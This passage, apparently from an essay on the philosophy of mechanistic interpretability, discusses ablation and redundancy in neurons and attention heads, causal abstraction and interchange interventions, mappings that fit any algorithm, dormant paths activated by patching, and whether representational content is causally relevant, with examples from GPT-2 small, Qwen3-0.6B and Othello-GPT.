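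Disjoint subsets can also arise without any special relation between the neurons. Suppose a model prefers "Scar" by a margin of 2, and overwriting any one of four neurons lowers the margin by 1.1. Overwriting any two then flips the answer, so the four neurons can be split into two disjoint pairs that each flip it. If the margin were 4, flipping the answer would take all four neurons, so there would be no disjoint subsets. Yavuz's results broadly fit this picture. The neurons' effects were nearly additive, although the combined effect of a subset was usually somewhat smaller than the sum of its neurons' individual effects. Disjoint subsets appeared on 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4, and on 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the exact contrast needs confirmation.

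Yavuz tested every subset of twelve neurons but chose the twelve partly for their individual effects, so the experiment could have missed other neurons in the model that matter only in combination.

A separate experiment shows why positive results call for caution, even when they seem by most standards to identify the neurons behind an answer. Yavuz asked Qwen3-0.6B to choose between two capital cities, such as Paris and Stockholm, and selected twelve neurons by how much zeroing them harmed the right answer. Zeroing all twelve cut the model's margin by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The neurons' effects were close to additive, and the same neurons mattered when Yavuz rephrased the questions or asked new ones.

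But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with those from questions about other capitals, the margin hardly changed. The neurons' activations barely depended on the question. They typically varied by about 0.12 around values of about 2.5, so zeroing them removed something close to a constant. The model relied on that constant, so the neurons did help to produce the answer. But they do not explain why the model chose Paris over Stockholm, since they would have had much the same values if the right answer had been Stockholm.

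## Experiments on features and computational variables

Explanations of a network's behaviour usually cite something more general than a particular head or neuron. Someone explaining why GPT-2 small answers "Mary" might say only that some attention head writes the right name into the residual stream. On an ordinary run, the main realizers of this property are the three name movers, but after an ablation they are other heads. The property is therefore a candidate for programming in Jackson and Pettit's sense, though they don't make this claim themselves.

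### Changing the realizer and keeping the property

If the property programs for "Mary", the model should still answer "Mary" when different heads realize the property. An experimenter could test this by stopping the usual heads from writing the name and having other heads write it instead. Ablating the name movers comes close to this test. The score hardly fell, and the known backups contributed much more than before, so the answer held while other heads wrote the name. Without the measurement of the backups, the small drop in score would not rule out the possibility that the answer never depended on any head writing the name.

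The test could also have failed if the backups had written the name just as strongly but the answer had changed because a later component responded only to name mover 9.9. Which head wrote the name would then have mattered, as it mattered to the conductor who detested Fred that the cough was Fred's. This can happen between heads in different layers, since head 10.7, for example, receives what head 9.9 writes but not what a backup in layer 11 writes. It can't happen between two heads in the same layer that write the same vector at the same position, because later components receive only the sum.

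"Some head writes the right name" is still too loose, because a head could write "Mary" so faintly that head 10.7 cancelled it. The property has to be that the heads write the name with at least a certain strength, defined independently of the outcome, for example as a fixed direct contribution to the score. If the threshold were just whatever strength made "Mary" win, citing the property would be as uninformative as saying that a glass broke because it was fragile.

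With the property defined this way, an active name mover is efficacious at the level of heads, since its output is one of the terms that raise the logit for "Mary". The property itself adds nothing to the sum, but it programs for the answer, and citing it conveys that the answer did not depend on one particular head. A backup head that writes nothing during the run is not efficacious and does not program for the answer.

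It is harder to show that the property makes a difference. With the name movers and all eight known backups removed, the score is still 1.27, so "Mary" still ranks above "John". Other heads may also write the name, or the network may get part of its margin in another way, such as by suppressing "John". To find out, an experimenter would have to change the heads' combined output, whichever heads contribute to it.

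### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction is a framework for these experiments. The experimenter proposes an algorithm, matches each of its variables to some part of the network, and checks whether changing that part affects the network the same way changing the variable affects the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the general theory, which scientists have also used to study weather patterns and human brains.

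Geiger and colleagues explain it with a task from research on animal and infant reasoning. The subject sees two pairs of objects and judges whether the pairs match. They match if the objects are the same within both pairs or different within both, so two identical shapes match two identical faces. One algorithm for the task uses two intermediate variables. B1 is 1 if the objects in the first pair are the same and 0 if they differ, and B2 is defined the same way for the second pair. The answer is "match" if B1 equals B2.

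A simplified version of their hand-built network has four inputs, each 0 or 1, and four hidden units:

h1 = max(0, x1 − x2)  h2 = max(0, x2 − x1)

h3 = max(0, x3 − x4)  h4 = max(0, x4 − x3)

The network's output Y is the absolute difference between h1 + h2 and h3 + h4, and the network answers "match" when Y is 0. No single unit corresponds to B1. When the first two inputs are the same, h1 and h2 are both 0. When they differ, one of the two units is 1 and the order of the inputs determines which, so the two units together realize B1 = 0 in two ways.

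To test whether h1 and h2 play the part of B1, the experimenter uses an interchange intervention, which is a form of activation patching:

1. Run the network on a base input, such as 1, 0, 1, 1. The first pair differs and the second is the same, so the answer is "no match".
2. Run it on a source input and record h1 and h2.
3. Run the base input again with h1 and h2 set to the recorded values.
4. In the algorithm, give B1 the value it has for the source input, leave B2 as it was for the base input, and work out the answer.
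5. Compare the two answers.

| First pair in the source input | h1, h2 | B1 | Y | Network's answer | Algorithm's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0 (same as the base) | 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | No match | No match |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | No match | No match |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | Match | Match |

The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if the answers agree for every base input, source input and variable. In a large model nobody can check them all, so researchers report the percentage of sampled cases that agree, known as interchange intervention accuracy. Geiger and colleagues write the general condition as

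τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

L is the network, H is the algorithm, and τ translates the network's states into the algorithm's. An intervention i on the network corresponds to an intervention ω(i) on the algorithm. Applying i to the network and then translating the result with τ must give the same outcome as running the algorithm under ω(i).

In the row for 0, 1, the realizer of B1 changes but its value does not, and the answer stays the same. Programming and causal abstraction both require this invariance. Causal abstraction also requires the result in the bottom row, where changing B1's value changes the answer. This brings it closer to difference-making, although a variable in an algorithm need not affect the answer on every input.

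If the first pair is 0, 1, zeroing h1 has no effect, because h1 is already 0 and h2 carries the information. But on the base input 1, 0, 1, 1, zeroing h1 changes the output from "no match" to "match". An experimenter who zeroed h1 only on inputs where it was already 0 would miss its role in realizing B1.

In the naming task, the corresponding variable would be the name that the heads write. Matching it to the three name movers alone would give a poor fit, because the backups can restore much of the original answer after the experimenter swaps in another name there. Matching it to the name movers and backups together should give a better fit, because the swap then overwrites the backups too. A poor fit can therefore mean that the experimenter has the right variable but an incomplete list of the components that realize it.

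### Why computational explanation might need abstraction

An algorithm can support conclusions about what a physical system would have done under different conditions only if interventions on the algorithm correspond to interventions on the system. Geiger and colleagues therefore propose the principle "No computation without abstraction". On this principle, a system implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is an abstraction of the system, possibly after the system is redescribed in new variables.

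The allowance for redescription matters because trained networks rarely resemble the hand-built one. In earlier work, Geiger and others trained a network on the matching task and could not find groups of neurons that corresponded to B1 and B2. They did find a correspondence after rotating the space of activations, so that each variable matched a set of directions. Their method, distributed alignment search, learns the rotation by swapping part of the rotated activations between two inputs and adjusting the rotation until the network's answers match the algorithm's. The network's weights stay fixed throughout.

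### Ablating a unit and ablating a feature

If a feature is spread over many neurons, ablating one neuron may not remove it. In Oskin (2026), *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, single units seemed not to matter, while the directions associated with them did. Oskin trained a 12-layer language model with 125 million parameters, in which about a quarter of each MLP was made of units with an explicit logical form. Each such unit computes two numbers between 0 and 1, A and B, and outputs A × B ("A and B") and A × (1 − B) ("A and not B"). One unit in the first layer distinguishes common function tokens, such as commas and "the", from content words such as "Nintendo".

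Ablating this unit's output, or flipping its B, changed the model's next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats. Nats measure prediction loss on a natural logarithmic scale, and a loss increase of 0.001 nats lowers the probability of the correct token by about 0.1% of its value.

Oskin then removed the direction for the function/content distinction from the first layer's output, which removes what every unit writes along that direction. This raised the loss 148 times as much as removing a random direction of equal norm. Removing the direction of another unit, which tracks sentence boundaries, raised the loss 228 times as much as removing a random one. The increase was also larger where one would expect it, by a factor of 1.6 at function words for the first direction and 4.2 for the sentence-boundary direction.

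Oskin concludes that the individual units are redundant rather than irrelevant, because training spreads each feature over many units. On this reading, a unit is like one decaying atom in a piece of uranium.

The figures do not fully establish this, because Oskin gives the effect of the unit in nats but the effects of the directions only as ratios. If removing a random direction had an effect of 0.000005 nats, 148 times that would be 0.00074 nats, which is still below the limit reported for the single unit. A random direction is also a weak baseline, because most directions in the layer's 768-dimensional output may carry little that the model uses.

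Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, found that a control of this kind can fail to catch a misleading result. Eftekharizadeh added a sentence to multiple-choice questions saying that an expert favoured a particular wrong option, which made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. Eftekharizadeh then tested whether the models used the expert's suggestion again when explaining their answers. In the most promising case, intervening on a direction that encoded the suggestion had a clearly larger effect than intervening on a random one. But a direction fitted by the same procedure to scrambled labels, which no longer indicated which option the expert favoured, reproduced 61–76% of the effect. Oskin's experiment would be more convincing with a similar control, such as a direction fitted to scrambled word categories that removed as much of the layer's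 activity.

"Redundant" is also ambiguous here, because it could mean that a unit contributes little or that other units can replace it. Suppose 1,000 units each reduce the loss by 0.0005 nats and their effects simply add up. Ablating one would raise the loss by less than 0.001 nats and ablating all of them would raise it by 0.5, although none could take over from another. Ablating the feature's carriers in larger and larger groups is one way to distinguish the two cases. The loss should rise steadily if the units contribute independently, but stay low at first and then rise sharply if they can replace one another.

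Oskin did not run this test on the carriers of either feature. The nearest evidence comes from removing whole blocks of logical units. Removing the blocks from all 12 layers at once increased the loss by 5.16 nats, whereas the increases from removing them one layer at a time added up to about 3.5. So some blocks seem to compensate when others are removed. But removing only the first layer's block, which contains the function/content unit, increased the loss by 2.23 nats, so the rest of the model could not replace it. Oskin's results are good evidence that a negligible effect from one unit does not make its feature unimportant. They do not show whether the unit was redundant, a minor contributor, or merely active at the same time as the feature.

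### Mappings that fit any algorithm

There is a serious objection to letting experimenters freely redescribe a network before matching it to an algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any algorithm is an abstraction of any network if there is no limit on the redescription. Roughly, this is because a network's activations often retain all the information in the input, so a powerful enough mapping can compute the algorithm's variables from them. The experimenter may then credit the network with a computation that the mapping performs.

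Sutter and colleagues also produced such mappings in practice, reaching 100% interchange intervention accuracy on the naming task with language models whose weights were still random. These models had learned nothing, so the score cannot have come from an algorithm for finding the right name.

Hilary Putnam and John Searle made an earlier version of this objection. They argued that, on a loose enough standard, almost any physical object implements almost any computation. Requiring the causal structure to match was supposed to prevent this, but Sutter and colleagues' result suggests it is not enough.

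One of Geiger and colleagues' examples shows how redescription can assign a role to an unused part. They describe a circuit that computes the final answer to the matching task directly from all four inputs. It also compares the first pair, but nothing uses the result, so deleting that comparison would not change the answer. The circuit can still be redescribed to fit the step-by-step algorithm, with the unused comparison as B1, but "setting B1" then involves both fixing the comparison's value and replacing the function that computes the final answer.

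The most common safeguard is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. Sutter and colleagues agree that this avoids the problem, but point out that it assumes networks encode information linearly. Geiger and colleagues mention exceptions in small recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly, though as of 2025 they knew of no pretrained large language model that encoded a causal variable non-linearly.

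In a more unusual reply, Geiger and colleagues are also inclined to accept that even a contrived mapping shows that a network implements an algorithm, because the mapping still identifies changes that would control the network's behaviour. But they think such a mapping lacks predictive value. If a child solves the matching task with faces by comparing each pair and then comparing the results, the child should also be able to solve it with arrows. A mapping would support that prediction only if it followed how the system works. They cite an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which variables found with linear mappings helped predict how a model would behave on altered versions of its task.

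This reply seems right about what makes an explanation useful, but accepting it means granting that abstraction alone does not make an explanation good. It also suggests checking that a mapping works on kinds of input that played no part in choosing it, and that it fits a trained network much better than an untrained one. Sutter and colleagues found that the mapping needed for a perfect fit became simpler as training progressed, so a mapping's complexity may be evidence of how much of the computation belongs to the network.

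### Interventions that activate unused paths

Linear mappings have their own problem, which Makelov and colleagues described in 2023. Patching a direction can change the output through a normally dormant path. Suppose a component outputs two numbers, c and d. No later component uses c, which is 1 for one name and −1 for another. The network's output does depend on d, but d is always 0. The output is a score equal to r + 3d, where r comes from elsewhere in the network and equals 1.

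An experimenter now patches only the diagonal direction, an equal mix of c and d, using a source sentence with the other name. The component's value changes from (1, 0) to (0, −1), and the score falls from 1 to 1 − 3 = −2. Neither c nor d contributed to the score on the ordinary run, even though this result suggests that the diagonal direction carries the name to the output. Patching the whole component would have changed its value to (−1, 0) and left the score at 1.

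Comparing the two patches is therefore a useful check, but it is less reliable in a redundant network. Patching a whole component may leave the score unchanged because other components compensate, even if the direction inside it contributed to the score in the unpatched network.

Wu and colleagues, several of whom had helped to develop distributed alignment search, replied to Makelov and colleagues in 2024. They argued that some good explanations also meet the definition of an illusion, and attributed the reported cases to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their mappings. Even so, patching experiments rely on the assumption that no dormant circuit has been activated. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, want researchers to state such assumptions openly. They examined ten hand-picked interpretability papers, and none had a section that did so.

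In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) treat dormant paths as part of the wider problem that interventions can give activations values outside their natural range. This happens easily even when every number comes from a real input. Suppose the natural values of two neurons fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Combining the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc because it is r√2 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove a similar result for almost every other shape. They also found unnatural activations in experiments with three common methods, including a version of distributed alignment search.

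Some of this divergence is harmless. If the next layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, and an intervention adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, and the layer's output does not change.

In a harmful case, the intervention activates a path that natural inputs do not. Grant and colleagues built a small network in which the values of three hidden units add up to a score, and a positive score means class A. On natural A inputs, only the first two units are active. They took a B input and added the average difference between A and B inputs, a standard way to push a network from one class towards another. The score rose from 0 to 0.5 and the answer changed to A, but the third unit produced the entire increase. Someone who looked only at the answer would wrongly conclude that the intervention had shown how the network recognizes A.

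An unnatural activation can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues added a context variable to the network. The same intervention then produced A for some values of that variable and an unrelated class, C, for other values that would not normally have led to C.

Despite the divergence, the experiment supports the claim that adding the vector makes the network answer A, but it does not support a claim about how the network ordinarily arrives at A. The same distinction applies to a null result. An ablation might open a path that restores the output but never operates on natural inputs, and the recovery would then overstate how much redundancy the intact network uses.

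Grant and colleagues reduce the problem by penalizing mappings that produce activations far from natural ones with the same variable values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty made the activations more natural without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. They caution that the penalty reduces the risk of activating hidden paths but does not remove it.

### Whether content is causally relevant

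Researchers usually name features after what they represent, such as a person's name or the position of a piece on a board. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal pattern, from its content, what the pattern represents. Patching acts on vehicles, so the output may depend only on the numbers in the vehicle, and the content may be as irrelevant as the meaning of a soprano's words is when her voice shatters a glass.

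The philosopher Michael Rescorla addressed this worry in *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation* (2014), using an interventionist theory under which a property is causally relevant if suitable changes to it would change the effect. He also rejected the common view that digital computation is only the manipulation of symbols according to their form. If a computational model defines its states partly by what they represent, then intervening on those states also means intervening on their content, and content can affect the result.

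*Representation in large language models*, by Cameron Yetman, discusses an experiment that fits this approach well. Nanda and colleagues studied Othello-GPT, a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello from transcripts of games. They found directions in the network's activations that encoded whether each square was empty, held the current player's piece or held the opponent's. When they shifted the encoding of one square from "yours" to "mine", the predicted moves changed to match the altered board. The output changed as one would expect from what the activations represent, so the experiment shows more than that disturbing them has some effect.

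A critic in the tradition of Kim would answer that the experimenters changed the vehicle and the content together, and that the vehicle alone caused the effect. Changing the vehicle while keeping the content would help. If the same moves followed, the content would at least program for them. Changing the content while keeping the vehicle is harder, because it requires imagining a twin network trained on identical strings of symbols that recorded a different game with the same structure. The twin's activations and outputs would be the same, although it would arguably represent the other game. So the part of content that depends on the network's surroundings makes no difference to which symbols the network outputs. As with the belief about water, that part can still help explain why the output counts as a legal move in Othello.

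Another difficulty is that content may be relevant only by definition. Geiger and colleagues suggest that a state can get its content from its role in an algorithm. On this view, because h1 and h2 play the part of B1, they represent whether the first two objects are the same. If playing that part just means producing the right answers, citing the content adds very little to an explanation of those answers. But the role also includes what causes the state, so it is a substantive discovery that a state tracking whether two objects are the same also leads to answers that depend on whether they are.

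According to Yetman, an internal state represents a feature if it meets four conditions: it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Yetman treats a null result in a test of the last condition as showing that the state has no such role. But Yetman also warns that the behaviour might have had another sufficient cause, so the test can support the claim that a state has a role but cannot refute it.

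Yetman's proposed solution is to rerun the model on the same input, removing a different possible cause each time. Yetman compares this to using a time machine to investigate why a house burned down after a grease fire and a lightning strike. If the house still burns when either one is prevented alone, Yetman concludes that its burning was overdetermined. But the house would also burn both times if an arsonist had started the fire and neither the grease nor the lightning had contributed. Preventing both together would test for that.

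A representation can also be accurate without having a role on a particular occasion. Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game, Othello-GPT often computes its next move before it computes the board state. Yetman's explanation is that almost every empty square is a legal move by then, so the network doesn't need the board state to choose one. If changing the board representation had no effect on such a move, there would be no need to look for a backup mechanism to explain why.
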